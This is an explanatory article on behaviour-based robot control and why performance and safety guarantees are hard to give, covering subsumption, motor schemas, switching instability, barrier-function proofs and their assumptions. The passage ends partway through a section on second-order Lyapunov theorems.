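# Guarantees for behaviour-based robots: why they are hard to give without testing the whole system

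## Behaviour-based robots and the guarantees asked of them

A behaviour-based robot is controlled by several simple modules that run at the same time. Each module, called a behaviour, turns sensor readings into a proposed action for one purpose, such as avoiding obstacles or heading for a target. A rule called arbitration then picks one of the proposals or blends them, and the result goes to the motors. The approach dates from the mid-1980s. Harper and Winfield, in *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control*, described it as the approach of choice in mobile robotics research, and added that no methods existed for assuring the dependability of such robots. The lack of such methods hardly matters in a laboratory demonstration, but it matters a good deal to a hospital or warehouse, which has to decide before the robot arrives whether it will do its job and whether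 it might hurt someone.

### From planning to reacting

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers divided a mobile robot's controller into sensing, planning and execution systems (Gat, 1998, *On Three-Layer Architectures*). The sensing system built a description of the world, the planning system worked out a sequence of actions from it, and the execution system carried out those actions.

The best-known robot of this kind was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970. Shakey operated in bare, carefully lit rooms with evenly coloured walls and dark baseboards that marked the edge of the floor. The only objects were large painted blocks and wedges. Rodney Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics*, argued that Shakey worked only because people had engineered its surroundings. He also noted that robots built this way could often take one to five minutes or more to complete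 one pass through sensing, modelling, planning and acting. The plan would not account for a person who stepped into the corridor during that time.

Brooks, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had set out his alternative in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). He divided the controller by task. The lowest layer kept the robot from touching anything, the next made it wander, and a third picked out distant places and headed for them. Each layer had its own route from sensors to motors. A higher layer took control by suppressing signals inside a lower one and substituting its own, while the lower layer kept running. If the higher layer produced nothing in time, the lower layers still produced a sensible action. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture and listed among its advantages that builders could debug one layer at a time.

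His robot was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonars. With only the lowest layer running, it found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. With the second layer added, it set off in a new direction about every ten seconds.

Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, also ran many behaviours at once but combined them differently. He borrowed from a model of how a frog detours around a fence to reach a worm, in which the worm attracts the frog and the fence repels it. Each of his motor schemas produces a velocity vector (a speed and a direction). One schema pulls the robot towards its goal, another keeps it on the path, and a separate one pushes it away from each obstacle. The robot adds the vectors, checks that the total is within bounds and drives accordingly.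 Arkin criticised priority schemes because they choose one behaviour and cannot combine the results of several.

Behaviour-based controllers are largely reactive. They act on current sensor readings, with little or no stored model of the world and no planning. In practice, some systems depart from this description. Arkin's schemas ran beneath a route planner, and Toto, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, stored landmarks.

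### One control cycle of a delivery robot

For example, a small wheeled robot that carries parcels along office corridors might have three behaviours. *Go to goal* outputs a velocity of 0.5 metres per second towards a radio beacon at the target door, or nothing if the robot has lost the beacon. *Avoid obstacle* outputs nothing until the range sensors detect an object within 0.6 metres. It then outputs a velocity directly away from the object, with a speed inversely proportional to the square of the distance, as with the sonar repulsion in Brooks's robot. *Wander* outputs a small velocity in a random direction.

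Ten times a second the controller reads the sensors, runs all three behaviours, applies the arbitration rule and sends one command to the wheels. Suppose that the door is straight ahead and that a cardboard box stands half a metre away, 30 degrees to the right. With the strength of the repulsion set at 0.1 divided by the squared distance, avoid obstacle pushes at 0.4 metres per second, backwards and to the left. The proposals, and the commands that result from them, are these:

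| | Forward (m/s) | Left (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to goal | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Avoid obstacle | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Wander | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Command under priority arbitration | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Command under summation | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Under priority arbitration the designer ranks the behaviours: avoid obstacle first, go to goal second and wander last. Avoid obstacle is active, so the controller sends its proposal to the wheels and discards the other two, and the robot backs away. Once the box is more than 0.6 metres away, avoid obstacle becomes inactive and go to goal takes over. Wander controls the wheels only when nothing is near and the beacon is lost. Harper and Winfield describe the component that does this as a suppression switch, which lets the lower-ranked module's signal through unless the higher-ranked module is active and its signal replaces the lower one. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive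 Programs for Agent Control*, gets a similar effect in software with an ordered list of rules. The robot continuously checks the conditions from the top and performs the action attached to the first one that is true.

The designer decides how to rank the behaviours, and avoidance need not come first. In Brooks's robot, higher layers suppressed lower ones, and avoidance was the lowest. The wandering layer could override the avoidance layer's retreat commands because it factored the same sonar repulsion into its heading.

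Under summation, the robot adds the three vectors and moves at about 0.29 metres per second, a little under 60 degrees to the left of the door, which takes it past the box. The robot reverses in one case and advances in the other, even though the behaviours and sensor readings are identical in both.

Vectors can also cancel, which stops the robot. Arkin describes a robot with instructions to move ahead, stay on the sidewalk and avoid obstacles. It stops when an obstacle blocks the whole width of the sidewalk. Arkin let the schemas communicate, so that once the robot had stopped, the schema that held it on the path weakened and the robot could leave the sidewalk, pass the obstacle and return. Whether this remedy works depends on where the robot is, because in a hallway it would drive the robot into a wall. There, Arkin had the robot stop and invoke the planner.

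### Emergence, and why designers wanted it

The delivery robot's detour around the box results from two behaviours, an arbitration rule and the position of the box. Its program contains no instruction to go around a box. Roboticists use the term emergent behaviour for something the whole robot does as its behaviours interact with one another and with the surroundings, though no single module specifies it. Another example is Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis, which was controlled by a network of 57 small state machines. It walked over rough terrain although nothing in the network specified a path for the body.

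Designers wanted emergence because it spared them from anticipating everything. The delivery robot will steer around a chair, a bicycle or a suitcase by the same rule, provided that its sensors detect them, even if the programmer never thought of any of them. *Establishing A Priori Performance Guarantees for Robot Missions* describes behaviour-based programs as robust in this way to uncertainty about which environment the robot will meet.

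Baum and Brock (2022) took the title of *The World Is Its Own Best Model* from a remark by Brooks and tested the idea on a robot arm that opens a drawer and removes tennis balls while a person deliberately interferes. They gave each phase of the task its own controller. Instead of following a fixed order, the robot uses force and camera readings to determine which phase it is in at each moment, and so which controller to run. They argue that a fixed sequence is likely to fail at the first unforeseen disturbance, and that a plan with a branch for every contingency quickly becomes too complex.

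Relying on emergence makes a robot's behaviour harder for the designer to predict. In *Towards Performance Guarantees For Emergent Behavior*, Lyons and Arkin point out that it leaves the list of possible interactions between robot and environment open-ended, which they regard as a serious problem for formal analysis. They give the full program for a wander behaviour, which repeatedly chooses a random velocity and holds it for a fixed time. The program produces a sequence of velocity commands. Predicting where the robot will be also requires a model of the wheeled base, and predicting whether it will hit anything requires a model of the room as well.

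Emergence also produces results that nobody wanted. When sonar errors led Brooks's robot to choose a goal on the far side of a wall, the goal's attraction and the wall's repulsion nearly balanced. The robot, he wrote, "sits still defeated by the obstacle". A separate module that monitored idleness then started a search for another corridor.

### The parts of a guarantee

Brooks reported that his robot had run for a number of hours without hitting a fixed or a moving obstacle, and he added that the moving obstacles had been careful to move slowly. That is a candid record of past performance. An operational guarantee is a claim about future performance, made before use, and it has to state six things. For the delivery robot they might read as follows:

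- the exact robot and software version: this model, with these sensors and release 3.2 of the controller;
- the operating conditions: the second floor, in office hours, with loads up to five kilograms;
- the criterion: the parcel reaches the right door and the robot touches nobody;
- the time limit: ten minutes;
- the probability: at least 99 trips in 100;
- the confidence: how strongly the evidence supports that figure.

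In symbols, for a given robot and given operating conditions, the claim is

P(criterion met by time T) ≥ p

with T equal to ten minutes and p equal to 0.99.

A guarantee for a robot needs to include a probability, which is not obvious to someone used to ordinary software, where a program either meets its specification or does not. Lyons, Jiang and colleagues show why in *Characterizing Performance Guarantees for Multiagent, Real-Time Systems*, which they wrote for a United States defence agency that wanted robots to search for weapons of mass destruction. Their example is a robot that travels repeatedly from A to B. If motors, sensors and terrain are perfectly predictable, the robot either will or will not finish n trips by time t. Once the ground contains patches that slow the robot down, some runs succeed and others fail.

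A mission designer can ask whether the robot's average performance is good enough, which still gives a simple answer but hides how much performance varies between runs. The designer can instead ask in what percentage, p, of a very large number of runs the robot would finish in time. *Automatic verification of autonomous robot missions*, by O'Brien, Arkin and colleagues, describes verification software that gives its user a figure of this kind, the probability that the performance criteria will hold.

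Lyons and colleagues also ask how badly the robot fails in the remaining cases, which p does not measure. A delivery robot that is a minute late on one trip in a hundred has the same p as one that falls down the stairs just as often.

Nobody can observe p directly, which is why a guarantee also needs a confidence. Suppose engineers run 100 trial deliveries and 95 succeed. Another 100 would probably give a slightly different count, so the true success rate may lie somewhat above or below 95 percent. A confidence interval is a range calculated from the trial results by a method with a known hit rate. If the engineers repeated the whole set of trials many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, at least about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true rate. For 95 successes in 100, the standard exact calculation gives a range from roughly 89 to 98 percent, and a cautious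 buyer looks at the lower end. (Lyons and colleagues use the phrase "performance confidence" for the probability p itself, which is a different quantity.)

### Safety and liveness

The criterion in the delivery example combines two guarantees that engineers usually treat separately. Safety means that the system avoids every condition known to be hazardous, and liveness means that it achieves its purpose. Harper and Winfield insist that evidence for one supports no claim about the other. For example, a delivery robot that is switched off is safe but delivers nothing. If the robot's avoid obstacle behaviour were removed, it might deliver faster but run into people.

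For the robot that travels from A to B, Lyons and colleagues class whether it reaches B and whether it completes n trips by time t as liveness questions. Whether it avoids every obstacle and keeps its power consumption within safe levels are safety questions. Some guarantees cover only safety, such as a promise that the delivery robot will never exceed 0.3 metres per second within a metre of a person. This kind of promise is a behavioural bound, and it does not guarantee that the robot will deliver any parcels.

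Liveness is usually harder to guarantee, because it also depends on the robot's surroundings. A robot running one of Nilsson's rule lists, for example, will always reach its goal if every action, properly carried out, brings about a condition higher in the list, if at least one condition is always true, and "if there are no sensing or execution errors". Real robots make such errors, so Nilsson adds that occasional setbacks merely delay the goal as long as the actions usually have their normal effects. In a footnote he declines to define "usually" more precisely, though a buyer would need a figure for it.

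When Brooks reprinted his 1986 paper in his collection *Cambrian Intelligence* (1999), he wrote in the preamble that there had been "no decent mathematical analysis of the ideas presented in this paper". He did not rule one out, but he thought it would take very deep insights. Harper and Winfield quoted the preamble and offered stability proofs in reply. Brooks had earlier argued that a proof of correctness in an abstract model may mean little, because the effects that matter most to a real robot, such as a sonar pulse that glances off one surface and returns from another, are extremely difficult to model. He still wanted theoretical tools that could predict performance.

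In one early attempt at proof, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling generated provably correct programs for Flakey, a robot that worked in ordinary offices. Brooks cautioned that the proofs might be only as good as the models of the sensors and motors they relied on.

### Learned policies

Many newer robots instead use a learned policy, which is a controller (usually a neural network) that engineers train to map sensor readings, and sometimes instructions, to actions. Like a behaviour-based controller, it typically acts on current sensor readings without an explicit model of its surroundings, and each action changes the next readings. These shared features cause most of the difficulty in giving guarantees. The robot's performance again depends on controller, body and environment together, and a guarantee needs the same six parts.

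A behaviour-based robot is easier to inspect than a network trained as a single piece. If the delivery robot reverses into a wall, an engineer can replay the sensor readings and find the behaviour that issued the command. Harper and Winfield chose their version of the subsumption architecture partly because it allows this kind of tracing. They left machine learning out of their method because they considered inference from examples logically unsound and the safety of components built that way difficult to argue. A network trained as a single piece has no separate avoid-obstacle module to inspect, and its operating conditions are harder to state. The 0.6-metre threshold applies to anything the range sensors detect, whereas a learned policy's response to an unfamiliar object depends on its training examples in ways that an engineer cannot determine by inspection alone.

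The two families overlap. Genghis learned to coordinate its leg-lifting behaviours by falling down, and in Baum and Brock's drawer robot people wrote the controllers while a trained classifier interpreted the camera images. Only some kinds of evidence therefore apply to both families. Counting successes in trials works for either, since it doesn't depend on how the controller works inside. A proof that reasons from separate behaviours and a known arbitration rule cannot be applied to a network trained from end to end, which has neither.

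## Mathematical analysis: why behaviours that work separately can fail together

Suppose that engineers test each of the delivery robot's behaviours alone. Go to goal finds the beacon on an empty floor, and avoid obstacle keeps the robot clear of everything that comes near. These tests do not guarantee that the whole robot will work, because behaviours that pass them can still fail when combined. Some examples of such failures are simple enough to check by hand.

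### Commands that cancel

Take a robot that sums the outputs of two behaviours. Go to goal outputs a velocity of 1 metre per second towards the target, whatever the distance. Avoid obstacle outputs 0.25/d² metres per second directly away from an obstacle d metres away. If the obstacle stands exactly between the robot and the target, the velocities point in opposite directions, and the robot's forward speed is

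v = 1 − 0.25/d²

Two metres from the obstacle the robot moves at 0.94 metres per second, and one metre from it at 0.75. Its speed reaches zero when 0.25/d² equals 1, at d = 0.5. If someone nudges the robot closer, v becomes negative and the robot backs out to half a metre again. Both behaviours are working as their designer intended, but the robot has stalled. With its weaker pull of 0.5 and push of 0.1/d², the delivery robot would stall about 0.45 metres from a box directly in its path.

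How long the stall lasts depends on the obstacle's shape. If the obstacle is a thin post, a slight sideways displacement turns the repulsion sideways too, and the robot slides around it. Arkin added a noise schema for this case, which outputs a small random velocity for long enough to shift a stationary robot. In front of a wide wall, the repulsion stays perpendicular to the wall, and the attraction to the goal pulls the robot back to the same spot after every small nudge. For dead ends, Arkin set a deadline, after which a planner computed another route. He also found the trap useful at a closed lift door, where the robot rocks about until the door opens and then drives on.

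*Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Koren and Borenstein, 1991) analysed the family of controllers, including Arkin's schemas, in which targets attract the robot, obstacles repel it and the sum of these forces steers it. Koren and Borenstein had built such a controller for a robot called CARMEL. They regarded getting trapped as the best-known problem, but one that recovery rules or a planner could solve. Another problem occurs at doorways, where the repulsions from the two door posts combine to push the robot straight back from the opening, so it may turn away from a gap it could fit through.

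Their main concern was oscillation. They combined the equation for the steering motor with one for the changing distance to a wall, and found that a robot driving alongside the wall holds a steady course only if

N × V × (τ + T) < 1

Here V is the robot's speed, τ is the response time of its steering, T is the interval between sensor updates, and N measures how sharply the commanded heading changes with distance from the wall. V multiplied by (τ + T) is roughly how far the robot travels before its steering has responded to what it sensed. In a corridor, where both walls repel the robot, the condition for a push that falls off as 1/d² becomes

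L³ > 4 × W² × V × (T + τ) × f

L is the distance from the robot to each wall, W is the robot's width, and f is the strength of the repulsion relative to the attraction. Koren and Borenstein used f = 0.8, T = 0.065 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds at full speed. If W is the 0.8-metre diameter of CARMEL's sensor ring, L has to exceed about 0.84 metres, so the corridor has to be more than about 1.7 metres wide. In their runs, CARMEL adjusted its path smoothly when a wall jutted into a wide corridor, but in a narrow corridor the same disturbance made it swing more and more widely and then collide. Koren and Borenstein switched off the sensors and entered obstacles by hand to make the runs repeatable, so the walls existed only in the robot's map, though its mass, motors and delays were real.

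Lowering f would steady the robot and let it pass down narrower corridors, but it would also make the robot hit obstacles in open ones. They had chosen 0.8 because it was just enough for CARMEL to clear a small obstacle head-on at top speed. They complained that researchers with slow robots did not notice the problem, and one reason is that driving at half speed reduces the required width to about 1.3 metres. Arkin's robot moved at only about a tenth of a metre per second and still weaved from side to side in tight spots, because each sonar scan took two or three seconds. He expected faster processing to cure the weaving and higher speeds to make it worse, and both expectations are consistent with the formula.

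Koren and Borenstein abandoned potential fields for a method that *The Vector Field Histogram* (Borenstein and Koren, 1991) describes as able to avoid unknown obstacles while steering towards a target. They reported smooth motion with it on the same hardware at the same sampling rate. Their criticism therefore applies to one way of combining behaviours, and a designer can choose another.

### Two bounded motions with an unbounded sum

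A subtler failure comes from timing. Jaeger, in *Modulated Modules*, writes each behaviour as a set of differential equations, which give the rate at which its variables change at every moment. Some quantities in the equations come from sensors or from other behaviours, and he calls these coupling variables. His example has two variables of its own, x₁ and x₂, which one can picture as a robot's position on a floor. The behaviour drives the robot at right angles to the line that joins it to a centre (c₁, c₂), at a speed equal to its distance from that centre:

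x₁′ = −(x₂ − c₂)
x₂′ = x₁ − c₁

If the centre is fixed, the robot circles it for ever at a constant distance. Now let the centre itself move around the origin in a circle of radius 1, so that c₁ = cos t and c₂ = sin t. A designer might expect the robot's circle simply to travel with the centre. A robot that starts at the origin, one unit from the centre, would then never be more than two units from the origin. In fact its path is

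x₁ = t sin t
x₂ = −t cos t

One can check this by differentiating each line and comparing the result with the original equation:

- The derivative of t sin t is sin t + t cos t. The equation requires −(x₂ − sin t), which is −(−t cos t − sin t), or t cos t + sin t.
- The derivative of −t cos t is −cos t + t sin t. The equation requires x₁ − cos t, which is t sin t − cos t.

Both pairs match, and the robot is at the origin at t = 0. Its distance from the origin is the square root of t² sin² t + t² cos² t, which is t. After ten turns it is about 63 units away and still spiralling outwards.

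The behaviour's equations include the centre's position but not its velocity, so the robot always lags behind the centre's movement. Because the robot and the centre take the same time to complete a turn, the errors add up, like well-timed pushes on a swing. This build-up depends on the two times matching exactly. If the centre circled ten percent faster, the robot would stay within 20 units of the origin, though that is still ten times the designer's estimate.

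Jaeger's remedy is to add the missing velocity, (−sin t, cos t), to the equations:

x₁′ = −(x₂ − sin t) − sin t = −x₂
x₂′ = x₁ − cos t + cos t = x₁

The robot now keeps a constant distance from the origin and, seen from the moving centre, circles it as it would circle a fixed one. Jaeger proves this result in the simplest case, a behaviour with one variable and one coupling variable, and states the general version without giving the full proof. He also gives a term that compensates for combined changes in position, size and speed. If other parts of the system shift a behaviour's pattern of motion by s and enlarge it by a factor a, the designer adds (a′/a)x + a s′ for each variable x. The behaviour then keeps its type of motion however fast s and a vary.

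The method has limits, most of which Jaeger states himself. The coupling variables have to stay within a range where holding them constant at any values would produce the same general kind of movement. The robot also needs their rates of change, which its sensors may not supply. Jaeger suggests letting the whole behaviour respond slightly late, so that the robot can calculate the rates from readings it already has. The robot then circles the place where the centre was a moment ago. If only the rates are late, by a tenth of a time unit, the spiral comes back at about a tenth of its original speed. A designer also cannot use the technique to decide which behaviours a robot should have or how they should interact.

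*Dual Dynamics* (Jaeger and Christaller, 1997) partly addresses the design problem by restricting where abrupt changes can occur. Each basic behaviour has one set of equations that computes its movements and another equation that sets its activation, a variable between 0 and 1. Only the activation equation may change character, and it is the only part that higher-level behaviours such as "work" or "replenish energy" can influence. Jaeger, then a novice in practical robotics, wrote about 50 such equations for a Lego robot. He needed only two days for testing and tuning, and could almost always work out from the robot's faulty behaviour where the fault lay. This is the designers' own account of one robot, without a comparison to another method, and they note that the scheme cannot handle video input.

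### Switching between stable controllers

Priority arbitration adds nothing together, so commands cannot cancel. But if a box stands directly in front of the delivery robot, avoid obstacle drives it back to 0.6 metres, go to goal drives it forward again, and the robot shuttles to and fro. Switching can also do worse than waste time. Lecture slides from Tallinn University of Technology, TalTech's *Stability of Hybrid Systems*, give an example under the heading "Stable + Stable = Unstable". One can read x₁ and x₂ as two errors that a controller should bring to zero, such as a robot's deviation from its path and from its heading:

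| | Rate of change of x₁ | Rate of change of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | −x₁ + 10x₂ | −100x₁ − x₂ |
| Controller 2 | −x₁ + 100x₂ | −10x₁ − x₂ |

Either controller alone brings both errors to zero from any starting point. The arbitration rule runs controller 1 while x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and controller 2 while they have the same sign. Starting from an error of 1 in x₁, the equations give these values at each switch:

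| Time | x₁ | x₂ | Controller that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −3.0 | 2 |
| 0.10 | −9.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 27.2 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 82 | 0 | 1 |

Under controller 1 alone, the error would also have grown to 3.0 at first, but would then have shrunk to 0.9 by time 0.10. Each controller lets the error grow for a quarter of a turn before reducing it, and the rule switches controllers at the end of every growing phase. If the designer swaps the two conditions, the error instead falls to about 30 percent of its size at each switch. The controllers are the same in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference. Conversely, Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, point out that careful switching between unstable controllers can produce a stable system, so a behaviour that fails its separate test may still be acceptable as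 part of the whole.

One way to exclude instability is to find a common Lyapunov function, a single measure of error that falls continuously whichever controller is running. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues) reports that for linear controllers such as these, such a function exists exactly when the system is stable under every possible switching pattern. The paper also describes families of controllers that are stable together whenever each is stable alone, for example those whose matrices give the same product in either order. It warns that few systems have the related properties that such results rely on, and that small changes in the numbers can destroy those properties.

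A designer can also require a minimum time between switches. Lin and Antsaklis attribute the instability to frequent switching, which leaves too little time for the error growth caused by each switch to die away. In this example, each controller can magnify an error by a factor of at most about 3.2 before the error decays steadily, and waiting 1.2 time units between switches is enough to cancel that growth. If the units are seconds, a robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in that time, so an avoid-obstacle behaviour that has to wait that long may not protect someone who steps out of a doorway. Lin and Antsaklis describe a looser rule that allows some quick switches as long as the average interval is long enough. This helps a robot that meets people occasionally, but it helps less in a crowded corridor, where people largely determine how often the robot switches.

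Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gives a condition that doesn't require a fixed waiting time. Each controller has its own measure of error, which must be lower each time the controller is switched on again than when it was last switched off. To apply this condition, an engineer has to know something about the states in which the switches will happen, and those depend on the surroundings.

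### The number of combinations

Even when every part is simple, there may be too many combinations to examine. Lyons and Arkin illustrate this with automata, which are models that list states and the events that lead from one state to another. One three-state automaton might describe a wheel controller and another the ground beneath the wheel. If they share no events, any state of one can occur with any state of the other, which makes 9 combinations. A third automaton of the same size makes 27. By the same multiplication, ten automata have 59,049 combinations and twenty have about 3.5 billion. In a realistic model, most of the automata describe the surroundings, so even a simple robot becomes hard to analyse in a complex environment.

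Shared events reduce the total by ruling out some combinations, but Lyons and Arkin expect few such events. To avoid building the full product, they analyse each automaton separately until it next exchanges a message with another. Their wander program has 5 states and a wheeled base has 6, so the full product has 30. They examined 17, going through the program once and the base twice, before and after the first velocity command. In a model of a robot with slipping wheels, the three parts had 2, 20 and 4 states, so they needed only the sum, 26, instead of the product, 160.

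The saving should grow with the number of parts, since a sum grows far more slowly than a product, but it depends on the parts exchanging few messages. Both examples were also small, with a robot base and the ground but no other moving objects. Lyons and Arkin named richer surroundings as the next step towards a verification tool.

### What no algorithm can decide

A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes and continuous variables that follow different equations in each mode. It suits a behaviour-based robot under priority arbitration, because the active behaviour is the mode and the robot's position and speed are among the variables. The natural safety question, called the reachability problem, is whether the system can ever get from its starting state into a forbidden one, such as contact with a person.

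In the 1990s Thomas Henzinger and co-authors proved that reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general. This means no algorithm can take any hybrid automaton and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it can reach a given state. The proof relies on the ability of a hybrid automaton to simulate a computer, with continuous variables that store numbers and modes that carry out a program's instructions. The automaton can be built to enter a certain mode if and only if the program halts. An algorithm for reachability could then determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do. Shorten and colleagues note that similar results exist for the stability of switched systems.

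This rules out a method that works for every automaton, including those built to imitate computers, but designers can still prove things about a particular robot. The stalling robot's forward speed, for example, falls to zero half a metre from the obstacle and is negative any closer, so a robot that starts further away on the same line can never touch the obstacle. Within the model, this is a complete proof of safety, and it also proves that the robot never reaches its target. Designers can also keep to restricted kinds of automaton for which an algorithm exists, or use a program that sometimes stops without an answer.

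### How often it happens

None of these results gives the probability that a guarantee needs. Jaeger's spiral and the unstable pair of controllers are constructed cases that depend on particular timing. Koren and Borenstein used a real robot, but they arranged the obstacles to bring out the faults and did not count how often such arrangements occur in buildings. Arkin wrote that replanning "should be needed only rarely", because his planner already routed the robot around known obstacles, but he gave no count of stalls to support this judgement.

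Some of the conditions can at least be measured. A hospital could survey its corridors to find how many are narrower than the 1.7 metres that CARMEL needed at full speed, but a trolley later parked against a wall would leave less room than the survey recorded.

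## Control-theoretic proofs: what they guarantee and what they assume

Proving that the stalling robot never touches its obstacle is easy because the robot moves along one line and a single equation gives its speed. Control theory, the branch of engineering for machines that use measurements to correct their own motion, has general methods for such proofs. Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system reaches its goal, which is a liveness property, and barrier functions to prove that it stays out of danger, which is a safety property.

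### Reaching a goal

Suppose that a robot has to stop at a charging dock. Its distance from the dock is e, and its controller makes it approach at a speed proportional to that distance:

e′ = −0.5e

To prove that the robot gets there, an engineer looks for a quantity V that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the robot arrives. Here V = e² will do. Its rate of change is

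V′ = 2e × e′ = −e²

which is negative at every distance except zero. V therefore keeps falling and cannot level off anywhere short of the dock.

In this case one could solve the equation and find that the distance halves about every 1.4 seconds. Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, published in 1892, is more useful for equations that nobody can solve. The engineer still has to find a suitable V, and Harper and Winfield point out that failing to find one does not prove the system is unstable.

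El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, gives a similar proof for an oven. The controller runs the heater at a fixed fraction of full power, calculated from the temperatures at which the oven would settle with the heater off and fully on. V, the gap between the actual and desired temperatures, always shrinks. The proof is correct, but it applies only at the kitchen temperature the designer assumed. Suppose that the two settling temperatures are 20 and 300 degrees and the cook wants 160, so the heater runs at half power. If the kitchen is ten degrees colder than assumed, both settling temperatures drop by ten degrees and the oven settles at 150.

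### Keeping away from a wall

*Control Barrier Functions*, a 2019 overview of the theory, describes safety as the "dual" of stability. A barrier function h measures how far the system is from a forbidden state. It is positive while the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The controller has to ensure that

h′ ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. This condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. Even if h falls as fast as the condition allows, it only shrinks by the same fraction every second and never reaches zero. The set of safe states is then forward invariant, which *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines as a set that the system never leaves once it has started inside.

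Take a robot that drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 0.5. Driving at speed v reduces h by v metres every second, so with α = 1 per second the condition becomes

v ≤ d − 0.5

The robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, at 0.5 when it is 1 metre away, and at 0.1 when it is 0.6 metres away.

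In a behaviour-based robot, this check can go between the arbitration rule and the wheels. It passes on any command that satisfies the condition and replaces any other with the closest command that does. The delivery robot, which approaches its beacon at 0.5 metres per second, would drive normally until it was a metre from the wall. The proof does not depend on go to goal, wander or the arbitration rule, so engineers can change any of them without proving the limit again. This is a considerable advantage for robots whose overall behaviour may change whenever one part does.

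### What the proof assumes

The wall proof relies on four assumptions:

- known dynamics: the robot moves at the speed that the controller commands, without delay;
- bounded disturbance: nothing else moves the robot, or only by a known amount;
- a correct state estimate: d is the true distance to the wall;
- enough actuator force: the motors and brakes can slow the robot as fast as the condition requires.

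Suppose the range sensor overestimates distance by 0.2 metres. When it shows 2 metres, the robot is actually 1.8 metres from the wall and should drive at no more than 1.3 metres per second, but the controller allows 1.5. The robot slows as it approaches and settles where the sensor shows 0.5 metres, which is 0.3 metres from the wall. If the error exceeded 0.5 metres, the robot would hit the wall while the controller still calculated a positive h.

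A disturbance has a similar effect. If a sloping floor makes the robot drift towards the wall at up to 0.1 metres per second on top of its commanded speed, it can end up 0.4 metres from the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under disturbances, the system stays within a somewhat enlarged version of the safe set.

The force available to the robot limits the choice of α. Setting α = 2 would allow the robot to drive at 3 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall. If its brakes can slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, it will still be moving at 1 metre per second when it hits the wall.

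### Robust proofs and test records

An engineer who knows the size of these errors can include them in the proof. For a range error of up to 0.2 metres and a drift of up to 0.1 metres per second, it is enough to require

v ≤ r − 0.8

where r is the sensor reading. The robot then stays at least half a metre away for every combination of errors within those limits. It also drives more slowly, at no more than 1.2 metres per second when the sensor shows 2 metres.

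Control engineers call a proof of this kind robust. Its main advantage over a record of test runs is that it specifies the changes it covers. Suppose the robot has approached walls a thousand times without coming too close, and a technician then fits a different range sensor with an error of up to 0.15 metres. The proof still holds, and the technician only has to confirm the error figure. The thousand runs show that the robot worked with the old sensor, but not how much larger the error could have been before the robot failed.

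A proof, however, covers only the changes it lists. If a laser range sensor's beam passes through a glass wall, its reading may be off by several metres. The proof would not apply in that case, but a thousand runs in a building with glass walls would probably have exposed the problem.

Some proofs allow for no changes. Engineers often express how much change is allowed as a gain margin, which is how far a machine's response to commands can differ in strength from the model before the controller makes the machine unstable. A low battery, for example, might weaken the response. One standard design, the linear-quadratic regulator, minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. If sensors measure every variable in the model, the machine remains stable as long as its response is more than half as strong as the model predicts. If they measure only some variables, engineers commonly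 add a Kalman filter, which estimates the rest from noisy readings. The combination, called an LQG regulator, is also optimal for its model.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that the combination has no guaranteed margin. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." He proved this with an example that has two variables and one sensor. If m is the strength of the real response divided by its strength in the model, the system can be stable only if

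1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

In this formula, f grows as the designer penalises errors more heavily relative to commands, and d grows with the amount of random disturbance the designer assumes. Both are greater than 4. If d and f are both 10, m has to lie between 0.92 and 1.01, so a response just over one percent stronger than in the model makes the system unstable. Larger values can make the range arbitrarily narrow. Doyle added that designers had often chosen such settings because they believed these made a controller less sensitive.

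Doyle's example shows that a proof of optimality does not guarantee robustness, though it does not show that every LQG regulator is fragile. He concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design separately. Therefore, only proofs that state which changes they cover have the advantage over test records.

### A Lyapunov basis for subsumption

The wall proof treats the behaviours as a source of arbitrary commands. Harper and Winfield attempted a more ambitious proof, that the behaviours in a subsumption controller achieve their goals even though they interrupt one another.

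They first had to extend Lyapunov's method to machines with momentum. Motors apply forces, which change a robot's speed gradually, so a robot that is moving away from its goal continues to do so for a while, however hard its motors push. V rises during that time, and the standard theorem does not apply. Their second-order theorems allow V to rise, provided that its rate of increase starts below a limit R and drops by at least a fixed amount D every second. V then never exceeds

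V₀ + R²/(2D)

where V₀ is its starting value. For example, if V starts at 4 and rises at 2 per second, and this rate drops by 1 every second, V peaks at 6 after two seconds and then falls. The height of a ball thrown upwards follows the same formula.

The theorems suit subsumption because they show when a behaviour can stay inactive. While V for a behaviour's own goal is already falling, the behaviour can leave the motors to lower-ranked ones. It has to take over only when V stops falling.

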